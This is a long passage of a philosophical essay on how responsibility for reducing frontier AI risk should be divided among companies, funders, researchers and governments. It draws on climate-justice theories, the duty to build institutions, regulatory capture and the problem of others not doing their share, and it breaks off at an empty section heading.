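It seems to me that innocent beneficiaries can owe something, though some people object that we should answer only for effects we caused, a view that *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017) summarises. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company did not choose the AI race, but a small charge on her gain would not wrong her. Not every gain should count, however. Everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe, and it would be perverse to charge a farmer in Malawi for surviving.

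Dividing responsibility by benefit fails when a developer takes large risks and gains nothing. If volunteers build a dangerous model and give it away, they owe nothing by benefit alone, and neither does a company that loses money on every model it sells. A reckless developer would owe less the worse its business did. Benefit is more useful as a supplement to other principles, to limit what an unwitting contributor owes and to assign some responsibility to people who profit from risks that others take.

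### Those best able to help

Caney defends an "ability to pay" principle for the costs that "polluter pays" leaves uncovered. The argument draws on a case in which the person next to you at a table suddenly falls seriously ill. If you are well placed to help, you should, even though you didn't cause the illness. Wealthy people may object that the problem isn't their fault. Caney replies that somebody blameless will bear the burden in any case, whether the wealthy, the poor, or, if nobody acts, the victims, and that the wealthy have the least to complain about. The same reasoning applies to the bankrupt AI company. Because they are able to help, governments, cloud companies that could refuse to run its model, and other developers that could build defences would have to step in.

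Caney measures ability by wealth, which works for dividing the cost of sea walls. The ability to reduce AI risk also depends on knowledge, access to the models and legal power, and a rich philanthropy may have none of these.

"Best able" also conflates how effective an agent would be with how great a burden acting would place on it. Miller makes this point in a passage quoted in Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid* (2019). The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be terrified of the water. If she is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer and the rescue would be a far greater burden for her, it isn't obvious that she should go. Ballivian objects that the burden has nothing to do with capacity unless it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. On this view, two equally good swimmers have the same capacity and an equally strong obligation, even if one is in a swimsuit and the other is in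 work clothes that the sea would ruin. Ballivian may be right about what "capacity" means, but if only one of them needs to go in, it should surely be the one in the swimsuit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Alder could cut some risk by 30% by spending $50 million on security, and that a government could cut it by 35% by spending $1 billion. The government's option is more effective but Alder's is far cheaper, so "whoever is best able" does not settle which of them is responsible. The conflict can be sharper for individuals, since the researcher best placed to reveal a hidden test result may also have the most to lose by revealing it.

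The capacity principle fails when agents choose to be incapable. Suppose that Cedar has spent years building a large safety team and Dogwood has never hired one. Cedar is better able to test models, including Dogwood's, so by capacity alone Cedar bears more responsibility. Dogwood could even reduce its share by choosing never to learn how to test models. One could also count the abilities that a company should have built, but that would require examining its past conduct, and part of the appeal of the capacity principle was that it avoided arguments about the past.

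### Taking the principles in order

One way to combine the principles is to apply them one after another. Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, sets out the two stages of Caney's final view. First, people pay for the climate change they caused, unless that would push them below a decent standard of living. Then the wealthy pay for the rest in proportion to their wealth, and those who became wealthy through injustice pay more.

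Under these principles, AI companies would pay for the risks they create. Wealthy funders and governments would cover risks from bankrupt firms, anonymous developers and old research, and investors who had profited from reckless development would contribute a larger share.

Knight accepts the idea of mixing principles but makes three objections to this mixture:

- It treats pollution that is hard to avoid, such as heating a home in a very cold country, like pollution from a fast car.
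- It charges a moderate polluter who has devoted her life to justice more than a slightly cleaner person who spent stolen gold on wind turbines.
- It gives poor people a "license to pollute", since they pay nothing even if they choose dirty coal over clean energy that costs only a little more.

The last objection matters most for AI. In the climate case, exempting one poor household does limited damage because its emissions are tiny. But a single AI developer with a modest budget could release a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Rather than exempt small developers from expensive safety tests so that they can compete with larger ones, it would be better to require the tests and have somebody else pay for them.

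Dzah prefers to start with capacity. If a state that committed an injustice can't repair it, the duty passes to other states that can. For AI, this principle works well for developers that no longer exist. It works less well when the developer at fault can pay but a government is better able to, because the government should then try to make the developer pay.

### Weighing the principles together

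Under Miller's connection theory, when a situation is unacceptable to leave as it is, responsibility for fixing it depends on the links between each agent and the people who need help. Dzah lists six links: causing the situation, being to blame for it, being responsible for it as an outcome of one's choices even without blame, benefiting from it, being able to help, and sharing a community with those affected. The theory doesn't rank these links in a fixed order, but when they all point to the same agent, that agent is clearly responsible. If Alder created a danger, profits from it and could easily remove it, Alder should remove it.

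The theory helps much less when the links point to different agents. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller as saying that "there is no algorithm" for such conflicts and that people must rely on their intuitions about which links matter more. Dzah describes the six links as having equal weight, which doesn't quite fit Miller's account, because weighting them equally would itself be an algorithm.

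Brooks has criticised the theory for more than twenty years. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that a state could cause suffering abroad, be to blame for it, and still escape the duty to remedy it because another state has stronger links of other kinds. An AI company could exploit this weakness by admitting that it created a danger but arguing that governments are better placed to deal with it. Brooks also objects that no international mechanism exists to make the state that bears the duty help. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) proposes a two-tier procedure to repair the theory.

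Brooks also thinks that Miller is wrong to give these duties only to nations, since churches and perhaps professions can have the kind of shared identity that Miller thinks important. Brooks's example of such a profession is academic philosophy, whose members referee one another's papers without pay and often feel closer to their field than to their employers. Many AI researchers probably feel the same way about their own field. Brooks expects professions to play a much smaller part than nations, which seems sensible for AI too.

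### Sharing responsibility without shares

Other philosophers are less interested in dividing up a fixed burden. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starts with clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought goods through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor that used many small factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. A factory owner accused of abusing workers could truthfully say that competitors and customers left little room to pay more. Young would still punish owners who broke the law, but argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the process also shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together.

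Young admits that this leaves open how much each participant must do. The longer version of the same essay, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006), offers four parameters for deciding: power over the process, privilege (how much one gains from it), interest in changing it, and collective ability (whether one already belongs to a group that could act). Power resembles effectiveness in the capacity principle, and privilege resembles benefit. Contribution isn't among the four because it is what makes someone a participant.

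Responsibility can also depend on who has an interest in ending a harm, and victims usually have the most. Young thinks that garment workers share responsibility for ending sweatshops, though not blame for them, because they have the strongest reason to fight sweatshops and know the most about them. They often need support from people with more power. In the case of AI, this principle would give the public some responsibility, such as pressing for laws, even though the public did not create the danger.

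I think Young's approach suits customers, suppliers and small investors in AI better than it suits the frontier companies. It is meant for harms that arise when thousands or millions of people follow accepted rules and nobody can trace the result to particular decisions. Only a few companies train frontier models, and outsiders can trace much of the risk to their decisions.

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, treats responsibilities as tasks to be given to whoever can carry them out. Responsibility for a task need not be divided among those who share it. If two lifeguards watch the same pool, each is fully responsible for making sure that nobody drowns. A government and a company could likewise both be fully responsible for keeping a dangerous model off the market, even though they would split the cost of doing it.

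In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on collective responsibility, Marion Smiley raises as an open question whether a duty to remedy harm depends on who caused it, who is most capable of remedying it, or what is fair. A pluralist would answer that several of these count and none replaces the rest. That seems right to me, since each principle easily fails alone, but a pluralist still has to decide how much each one counts.

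### A worked division

An example with invented figures shows how much that decision matters. Suppose reducing the risk from frontier AI for a year costs 100 units. Each of the first three rows below divides the cost by one principle. The last two rows are weighted averages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Basis for dividing the cost (invented figures) | Companies | Researchers | Funders | Governments |
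|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Benefit | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Capacity | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| All three, equal weights | 42 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| All three, capacity counted twice | 38 | 8 | 24 | 31 |

Researchers bear a small share under every principle. The governments' share varies the most, from 10 units under the benefit principle to 50 under the capacity principle. Counting capacity twice moves about six units to governments, mostly from companies.

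With these figures, people could disagree a good deal about the weights and still agree that companies should bear the largest share. If contribution and benefit each have a weight of 1 and capacity has a weight of *w*, the companies' share is proportional to 100 + 25*w* and the governments' share to 25 + 50*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 3, so governments would bear more than companies only if capacity counted for more than three times as much as each of the other principles.

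Applying the principles in order gives a different result from averaging them. Suppose that 70 of the 100 units concern risks created by living, solvent agents, and the other 30 concern the remaining risks. A simplified version of Caney's method would divide the 70 by contribution and the 30 by capacity. Companies would bear 49.5 units, researchers 8.5, funders 16.5 and governments 25.5. Funders would bear less than under averaging because their profits no longer count.

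The figures in the first three rows are also open to dispute, as the chip supplier's two-thirds share showed. Better evidence could narrow those disputes, but it would not settle whether profiting from a danger matters more than being able to remove it. Few people would reject any of the three principles outright, so they mostly argue about the weights, and everyone has an interest in the answer. In this example, companies would do best by appealing to capacity, governments by appealing to benefit, and funders by appealing to contribution.

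Miller sees the same habit in international negotiations, where each party tends to pick the principle of justice that would require it to do the least. Miller doesn't dismiss this as hypocrisy, because anyone who argues from a principle has already given up the position that they should do nothing while everybody else acts. A fair division also has practical value where nobody can enforce one. Miller expects states to keep an agreement they think is fair if they can see others keeping it.

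Miller's own proposal for climate change is equal sacrifice, under which countries that can lift their people out of poverty would each give up the same amount of economic growth per person. For frontier AI, equal sacrifice would avoid the argument about weights, but a careful company would bear the same burden as a reckless one of the same size.

Percentages also make sense only for costs, because an action such as withholding a model can't be divided into shares. Effectiveness is a good guide to who should do a task, while contribution and benefit are better guides to who should pay for it. For example, government testers could examine a model and bill the company that built it and its investors. Separating the two questions would remove much of the apparent conflict between the principles, but it requires a public body with the power to collect the money. Where no such body exists, the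 company has to pay voluntarily or do the testing itself. If it does neither, there is a further question of what the other parties owe.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons and systems that pursue the wrong goals. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

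The participants rated seven kinds of actor: general-purpose AI developers, specialised developers, companies that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and members of the public affected by AI. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). General-purpose developers had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance bodies, which include governments, regulators and standards organisations, had 4 to 5 for most of them. The affected public had medians of 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues are less clear about infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data. They call these providers' responsibility "comparatively low" in one passage, but in another they list the providers among actors with moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

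The experts also rated how vulnerable each actor was, and the order was nearly the reverse. Median ratings were 4 to 5 for users and the affected public on almost every risk, typically 3 to 4 for developers, and 2 for infrastructure providers on most risks. One participant argued that giving responsibility to the affected public would add to the harm, because they lack the power to reduce the risk. Young would probably reply that the affected public could still organise.

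It is normal for people who face a danger to rely on others to prevent it, as airline passengers rely on mechanics to inspect engines. But Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation, binding standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people responsible, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing. They also worry that developers and governments could fail together, since competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules.

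The ratings support the common view that companies and governments should bear most of the responsibility. But they can't be used to weight the principles, because the survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence. Capability is close to the capacity principle and causal influence to the contribution principle, while obligation is what those principles are supposed to explain. An expert might have given governments a 5 for their legal powers and developers a 5 for creating the danger, and the scores would not show the different reasons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should. The list of actors also leaves out individual researchers, investors and philanthropies.

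The panel was not a neutral sample either. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Even a neutral sample of experts would not settle the moral question. Experts know more than most people about what a model can do and who could stop it, which helps them estimate contribution and capacity, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a company's past profits against a government's present power. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. They give the example of infrastructure providers, whose responsibility depends on how much one thinks a distant cause should count.

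## The duty to build institutions

A fair division of responsibility is of little use if nobody can make Dogwood do its share. One response is that where no competent institution exists, people's first duty to one another is to help create one.

The duty to build institutions is a second-order duty, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* traces to Onora O'Neill. In the climate case, first-order duties are to cut emissions, help people adapt, or pay for either. A second-order duty is a duty to get others to meet their first-order duties, for example by taxing carbon or campaigning for a tax. For frontier AI, testing a model is a first-order duty, and pressing for a law that requires every company to test is a second-order one.

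*Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (Caney 2014) distinguishes sharing a burden fairly from preventing the harm. Someone concerned only with fairness can stop once she has done her share, but preventing the harm also requires getting others to do theirs. Caney assigns that responsibility mainly to those with the power to change other people's behaviour.

### Kant and Rawls

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for a duty to create institutions in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He held that everyone has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a "civil condition", meaning life under public law, to secure that freedom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*). *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers, 2024) stresses that, for Kant, people can have rightful relations with one another only in this condition.

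The argument holds even when everyone acts in good faith. Two honest farmers can disagree about where a boundary runs, and neither has any reason to defer to the other. Without a judge, the stronger farmer gets the field. Alder's managers could likewise honestly conclude that a model is safe enough to release, but they would be deciding for millions of people who never agreed to let them. More careful managers would reduce the danger, but they would still be deciding without those people's consent.

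Frontier AI companies are already subject to states, so Kant's argument applies most directly to governments. The United States and China have no common authority above them. Kant did not think anyone could force states into a world government, and settled for a voluntary league. Such a league would probably not be enough to control AI, but it would be more than the two governments have now.

The lack of a legal obligation is a poor excuse for a company not to support a new regulator, because a duty to build institutions can exist before any court can enforce it. No court, for example, could have enforced a duty to create the first court. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2026) argues that Kant's duties to set up and maintain a state make sense only as moral duties, which bind individuals and rulers alike.

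John Rawls described a similar duty, the natural duty of justice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves". The duty is natural in that people owe it to one another regardless of what they have promised or which institutions they belong to. Valentini (2021) writes in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* that many philosophers use it as a "normative bridge" from what justice demands of states to what individuals should do when states are unjust or missing.

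In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko criticizes Rawls's arguments for the duty as sketchy and unsatisfactory. That matters less for frontier AI than for justice in general, because under almost any moral theory, preventing mass death is a good reason to build an institution.

### The argument in premises

The case for a duty to build institutions for frontier AI runs roughly as follows:

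1. Frontier AI exposes people to grave harm, and no existing institution can control the risk.
2. Voluntary restraint by companies won't control it either.
3. A competent institution would reduce it a great deal.
4. Anyone who can help to create an institution that would prevent grave harm, at reasonable cost to themselves, ought to do so.
5. So anyone who can help to create a competent institution for frontier AI at reasonable cost ought to do so.

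The European Commission and the US government each have some of the power needed to manage frontier AI risk, but no existing institution has enough to manage the risk as a whole. Voluntary restraint also seems insufficient, since a single careless developer could undo the caution of all the others.

The most doubtful claim is that an institution would help a great deal, since no agency could yet certify a much stronger model as safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that institutions are necessary for dealing with climate change but probably not enough, and that it is better to work out why people are failing in their duties before choosing a remedy. If AI companies race because they fear one another, a limit that binds all of them addresses the cause. If they release dangerous models because nobody can detect the danger, funding research might do more good than passing a statute.

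Even if every premise is true, it follows only that people have this duty, not that it comes first. Suppose that Alder creates 20% of the total risk and could immediately halve its own part through better testing, cutting the total by 10%. Suppose also that a regulator would halve the risk from every company. Alder's support for the regulator would then do as much good as its testing only if it raised the chance that the regulator is created by 20 percentage points, because half of 20% is also 10%. If both measures halve the risks they address, a company's break-even point always equals its share of the total risk.

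A large developer should normally put testing its own models ahead of lobbying for a regulator, because few companies could persuade a legislature to create one, and a new regulator might take years to start work. A developer like Alder can usually do both, since testing and lobbying need different staff. An ordinary citizen creates almost none of the risk, so campaigning for an institution may well be the most useful thing she can do.

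Rawls's proviso about cost excuses companies less than one might expect. Alder could lose its place in the market if it waited alone, but it would lose much less under a law that made Birch, Cedar and Dogwood wait too. A company that says it cannot slow down because its rivals would overtake it has therefore given a strong reason to support a binding rule.

The argument also doesn't specify which institution to build. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, notes that a responsibility to take political action leaves open what kind of institution to aim for. Alder might campaign for a federal agency, Birch for licensed private auditors, Cedar for a treaty, and Dogwood for stricter liability in the courts. All four could honestly say they were doing their duty while their lobbyists blocked one another's proposals.

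The duty must therefore include some willingness to accept imperfect proposals. A reasonable version would require a company to support any serious proposal that improves on current arrangements and doesn't block a stronger one later. Without that last condition, a company could claim credit for backing a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws.

People who can't agree on which institutions to build can still refrain from sabotaging the effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a negative second-order duty not to thwart efforts to tackle climate change, and cites work arguing that fossil fuel companies, electric utilities and some labour organisations went to considerable lengths to thwart them. The proviso about cost does little to excuse a company that breaks this duty, because lobbying against a law takes more effort than leaving it alone.

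### Whether companies have the duty

O'Neill (2001), in *Agents of Justice*, argues that when states are unjust or weak, other agents can make important contributions to justice of their own. She finds difficulties in such cases with the assumption that states are the "primary agents of justice" and everyone else contributes mainly by conforming to what just states require. This assumption underlies the common view that governments make the rules and a company's job is to obey them. Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, explains that on a view like O'Neill's, a company might have to take on primary responsibility when the state is unwilling or unable to secure justice.

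What companies may do depends heavily on whether a state is too weak to regulate or unwilling to. The American government showed in June that it has the power to act, when it took two of Anthropic's models off the market. If a state could regulate and chooses not to, companies can press it to regulate, but they have little excuse for taking its place. Internationally, no state is strong enough to bind every developer, so O'Neill's argument has more force.

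Williams uses a burning building to work out who should act first. A trained firefighter should go in first because that is their role. If there is no firefighter, someone who helped start the fire has a stronger duty to act than someone who merely happens to be strong. Williams therefore bases responsibility on both capacity and something close to the contribution principle. Frontier AI companies have the capacity to act and have contributed to the risk, so they have a duty to help reduce it, but this doesn't give them the authority to direct the response.

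*Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (Hsieh 2009) defends a similar duty from a more modest premise. Hsieh argues that because multinational companies have a duty not to cause harm, they must promote well-ordered institutions in host countries that lack them. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A company that trains dangerous models where no public body can check them is more likely to do harm. It can avoid this by helping to create such a body or by stopping training, so the duty to build institutions binds only companies that continue.

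Wettstein (2010), in *For Better or For Worse*, agrees that companies have this duty but denies that a rule against harm is enough to justify it. Wettstein argues that companies with political authority also have positive political responsibilities. Frontier AI companies have some of this authority because their managers decide which dangerous capabilities reach the public. On this view, a company that stopped training models might still have a duty to help build institutions for as long as it kept its influence.

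Hsieh also has to answer the objection that companies interfere when they promote institutions in foreign countries. An American AI company can reasonably lobby Congress as one voice among many, but the objection is more serious when the company presses a small country to copy rules that the company's lawyers drafted.

### The objection from capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. An AI company that helps write its own rules might make them too expensive for smaller firms to follow, or so weak that they mainly reassure the public.

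Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the objection against Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle who should decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have brought accusations of capture, and says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". One would hope so, but a company trying to capture its regulator would also say this.

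Anthropic's proposals are better evidence than its motives. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an American regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

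The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with a budget of $200 million would be exempt, so the claim that these rules would crush small competitors looks weak. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly stresses lowering hurdles for smaller companies.

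Exempting small developers protects competition but may leave the public less protected, because a small developer could still train a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train one may fall, and that a threshold based on what models can do may then make more sense.

The charge that the rules would be too lenient is more convincing. Each company would engage at least one independent evaluator, and Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding one. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, particularly when the stakes are high. It also lists, as a possible limit on the regulator, a rule that the agency could act only on specific failures and not on its own assessment of risk. Such failures include a missing report, an evaluator who lacked independence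 or access, or a finding by the company or its evaluator that a model was too dangerous. Under that rule, if a company chose a lenient but properly qualified evaluator who found no serious risk, government scientists who disagreed could do very little.

Officials ordered the June withdrawal without any published safety standard, which is a fair reason to limit an agency's discretion. Anthropic also offers the limits as options, alongside fast court review and equal treatment of similar models. Still, it would be safer to let the agency act on its own evidence and let the courts correct its mistakes.

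Some of the other proposals go against Anthropic's interests. Penalties would grow with global revenue, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Under the proposals, Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then only narrowly. An industry writing rules for its own benefit would more likely ask for immunity and a single weak national standard.

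Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November, with five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risk;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with employee-like access inside a company;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human direction;
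- pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and to leave existing liability intact. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but thinks the safety standards Anthropic holds up to the industry are still far too low.

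If a speed limit slowed every company by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead. If it applied only to the most advanced models, rivals could catch up. A legislature would need to know which kind of limit it was voting for, and should not rely on Anthropic alone for the answer.

Amodei's account of timing also deserves some scepticism. In June he argued that binding rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, so Anthropic first supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Early laws can target the wrong things, but Amodei also worries that even the action policymakers are now taking is at least a year behind the technology. Companies should not be the main judges of when the evidence justifies regulating them.

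### Other companies and political money

Several of Anthropic's rivals have moved towards its position, at least in public. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But supporting regulation in general commits a company to little, so its responses to particular rules are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Musk backed it. In 2025 Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, and Meta refused.

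A company can oppose one bill and still support competent institutions. When OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that AI safety rules should be federal, and national rules would reach more developers than Californian ones. But a company that makes this argument has a duty to work for a federal law, and if it only opposes the state law, it is using the argument as an excuse.

These positions matter more because AI companies and investors have committed money to promoting them. Leading the Future, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund favours a single national framework over differing state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator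 who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate funds to help elect state politicians friendly to the industry. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the June proposals. These early campaign commitments don't show how much each side had spent by the November elections.

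Spending to defeat a legislator because she wrote a safety law looks like a breach of the negative duty, unless the spender is also working for a law that would protect people at least as well. Anthropic's political spending passes that test more easily, but politicians who owe their seats partly to Anthropic may give the company's views too much weight when they write the rules, even if they and the company sincerely want strict ones.

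### Supporting, designing and controlling

Arguments about capture often fail to distinguish between supporting an institution, helping design it, and controlling it. A company supports an institution by arguing for it, giving it evidence, helping to fund it without conditions, and obeying it. It helps design the institution by proposing who the rules should cover and what tests they should require. It controls the institution when it can decide cases or block changes, for instance by choosing its own auditor or threatening to withdraw money the regulator depends on.

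Kant, Rawls, Caney and Hsieh all give grounds for a duty to support regulatory institutions. Kant's argument also rules out company control of them, since a company that controlled its regulator would still be the judge in its own case. None of the four gives companies a special right to design these institutions. The case for letting companies help with the design is practical, because they know things about their models that officials don't. That knowledge entitles a company to be heard but not to make the final decision. Legislators should also hear from its critics, its smaller rivals and the people at risk, and the regulator should be able to change the rules without the company's consent.

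When a state cannot act, as in the case O'Neill describes, companies may have to write and run temporary standards themselves, because otherwise there would be none. These standards need an end date and a public body that can take them over.

Anthropic's framework is mostly a proposal for how to design institutions, and Anthropic published it for anyone to criticise. Letting companies choose their evaluators would move it towards company control, but assigning evaluators at random in every case would largely prevent that. The White House Accord lets companies pick their own auditors, which gives them more control than Anthropic's framework does.

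*The agents of justice* (Hickey, Meijers and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes responsibility for justice from commitment to it, and suggests that a sustained commitment can create new responsibilities because others come to rely on it. A company that has spent years calling for binding rules should therefore expect people to notice how it treats rules it did not write. Anthropic supported the California and New York transparency laws, but Amodei had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, which would have required more.

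## What is owed when others do not do their share

New institutions take years to build, and some companies will do less than their share in the meantime. Suppose four companies each ought to spend $50 million a year on public defences against AI-enabled attacks, such as fixing flaws in hospital software, and one refuses. Philosophers call the missing $50 million "slack". The other three could take it up by paying about $67 million each, or stop at $50 million and leave the hospitals less protected.

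*Taking up the slack?* (Miller, 2013) gives fishing quotas as a real example of the problem. The stock stops shrinking if every country keeps to its quota, but if some overfish, the others have to decide whether to catch less than they are entitled to.

### Stopping at a fair share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on the people who comply with it when others don't. On Murphy's view, everyone who could help strangers shares the duty to do so, and each person owes only what she would owe if all of them contributed, so Alder would owe $50 million whatever Dogwood did.

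The standard test is Peter Singer's pond, where ten children are drowning and ten adults on the shore could each rescue all of them. Nine adults walk away. A strict fair-share rule lets the tenth stop after saving one child. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reads Murphy as accepting this kind of result even when there are only two children and saving the second would require very little sacrifice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, report that Murphy allows exceptions in some special emergencies, but not when emergencies keep recurring. Hackers' attacks on hospitals look like recurring emergencies.

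Kugelberg and Stemplowska make two objections. The first is that any moment for fixing the shares is arbitrary, since one adult might reach the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later. (For AI, a division made before Dogwood entered the market would give the other three larger shares than one made afterwards.) The second is that what each person owes already depends on what others have done. One adult might save all ten children without any sacrifice, for example, which would leave the other nine adults with nothing to do. If a duty can shrink because of what others do, it is hard to see why it can't also grow when they fail to act.

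Horton keeps the complaint about unfairness but gives it more weight as the extra cost grows. The complaint counts for little when that cost is small and a life is at stake. On this view Alder should probably accept the extra $17 million. It would have a much better case for refusing if Birch and Cedar defaulted too and its bill rose to $200 million.

Murphy's limit also covers only part of the AI case, because it applies to duties to help and not to the duty not to harm, which each person owes whatever anyone else does. A company training a dangerous model is creating the danger itself, so it has that second duty too. Alder can reasonably say that it has paid its share of the hospitals' defences, but this doesn't entitle it to endanger anyone.

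### The case for doing more

Miller takes a middle position. Justice requires only a fair share, but there can be a humanitarian obligation to do more when people badly need help. Miller thinks others may enforce duties of justice but not humanitarian ones, so a government could compel Alder to pay its own $50 million but could only urge it to cover part of Dogwood's. Miller's reason is that people who refuse to help are agents, unlike a fallen tree blocking the path to the pond, and they remain responsible for what they left undone. That is true, but as Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out, people do not usually see a wrongdoer's responsibility as a reason to withhold aid from the victims.

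Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, explains how doing more than one's share can be both a duty and an unfair burden. Those who refuse to help wrong both the people in danger and whoever steps in, because they dump a burden on the latter. Finley agrees with Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to step in. It counts against those who refused, for example in deciding what compensation they owe. On this view, Alder would owe the public its extra $17 million, and Dogwood would have to reimburse Alder.

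Finley's main real-world case is Italy. After a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than three hundred people, the Italian navy ran a search and rescue programme credited with saving about two hundred thousand people in a year. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Critics faulted the operation that replaced it for concentrating on border control, and thousands of people still die or go missing each year. Italy had a fair complaint against its neighbours, but it still had a duty to rescue the people in the water.

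People who shirk sometimes use each other's inaction as an excuse. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each able to save two easily and three at most. Smith and Jones do nothing, and the third swimmer saves three. Smith can say that his help would not have lightened her load, because with Jones still doing nothing, he and she would each have had to save three. Jones can say the same about Smith. Finley answers that both contributed to her extra burden, much as each voter contributes to a landslide that would have happened without that vote. Similarly, two AI companies that neglect safety work can't excuse themselves by citing each other's neglect.

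The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that if people knew others had a duty to take up their slack, they would be tempted to leave more of it. Finley leaves open whether this would happen. The question is serious for AI because any company can use published safety research without having paid for it. Alder would do well to take up slack in ways that benefit Dogwood little, such as repairing the hospitals' software rather than testing Dogwood's models for free, and to publish a record of who paid.

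### Six ways to respond

Taking up the slack is one of six responses to non-compliance that Caney lists for climate change. Each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Caney's response | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Aim for a less ambitious target | Accept a higher level of risk than one would have chosen |
| Reallocate responsibilities | Alder pays for defences that Dogwood should have funded |
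| Let the remedy burden third parties | Restrict a model so tightly that honest biologists lose a useful tool |
| Let victims burden the non-compliers | Threatened countries shut out Dogwood's products in ways that trade rules normally forbid |
| Compromise other ideals | Keep research secret despite the value of open science |
| Change the incentives | Create penalties, or persuade large customers to avoid Dogwood |

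Caney thinks no single response is right for everyone. It would be implausible to tell a Bangladeshi villager to cut her emissions further because others have not cut theirs, but it might be right to tell a wealthy American to do so. Likewise, a small AI company with one safety engineer can't do Dogwood's testing, though it can support penalties.

Some versions of these responses reward the people who caused the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Eric Posner and David Weisbach for a climate treaty that leaves no signatory worse off, which could mean compensating high emitters. A government could similarly pay Dogwood to delay a dangerous model. That might be worth doing once, but other developers would notice that Dogwood was paid for being reckless.

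### What a company can do alone

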